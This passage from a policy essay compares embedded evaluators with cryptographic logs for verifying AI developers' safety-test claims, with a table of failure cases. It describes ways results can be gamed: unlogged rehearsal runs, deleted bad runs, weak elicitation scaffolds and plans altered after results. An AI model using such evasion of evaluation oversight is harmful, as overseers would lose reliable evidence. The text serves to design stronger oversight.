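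On balance, a narrow reporting duty seems worthwhile for large developers, covering the runs behind their public safety claims. A regulator would need to check the reports and collect the fines, since the American rules on reporting clinical trials show that large penalties achieve little if they aren't enforced.

### Embedded evaluators or a log?

An embedded evaluator with access to internal records can find things that a cryptographic log can't reveal. Suppose the log shows ten confirmatory runs of the password-leak test, all reported, but the evaluator finds 200 rehearsals of the same test in the company's computing job records. The rehearsals ran on ordinary machines the week before, and none are in the log. The evaluator can also ask why the team chose one prompt over another, notice that a test for dangerous abilities used a weak scaffold, or recognise that two models with different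 hashes are the same product.

However, the evaluator sees only the records that exist and that the company is willing to show. A team could delete a bad run before the evaluator arrives, or keep it on a system the evaluator doesn't know about. METR's investigators had this problem at OpenAI, where they worked from files the company had selected. If the bad run had been attested, the log would still contain its opening entry.

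Outsiders can also use the log without having to trust anyone's character. To rely on an evaluator's report, they have to trust that the evaluator was competent, had enough time and wasn't afraid of losing access. Working alongside the company's staff every day may also make an evaluator more sympathetic to them. The Illinois rules on auditors' pay and financial interests would help if they also applied to embedded evaluators. It would also help to publish the details Staufer and colleagues ask for, especially how the company chose the evaluators and what they could see.

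| Problem | Embedded evaluator | Cryptographic log |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsals on ordinary machines | Can find them in internal records | Misses them |
| An attested run that the company later deletes | May miss it | Keeps the opening entry |
| Weak elicitation or an unfair choice of prompt | Can recognise it | Records the set-up at most |
| A plan changed after the results came in | May miss it if the company alters its files | Shows the date and hash of the original |
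| An evaluator who is careless or too friendly | Can't correct for this alone | Lets others check the count |

The log and the company's computing records work better together, because the evaluator can look for runs that appear in only one of them. A run in the log but not in the records suggests that somebody deleted a file, while a run in the records but not in the log may be a harmless experiment or a rehearsal. The evaluator needs access to the job records themselves for this, not just to a list the company has prepared.
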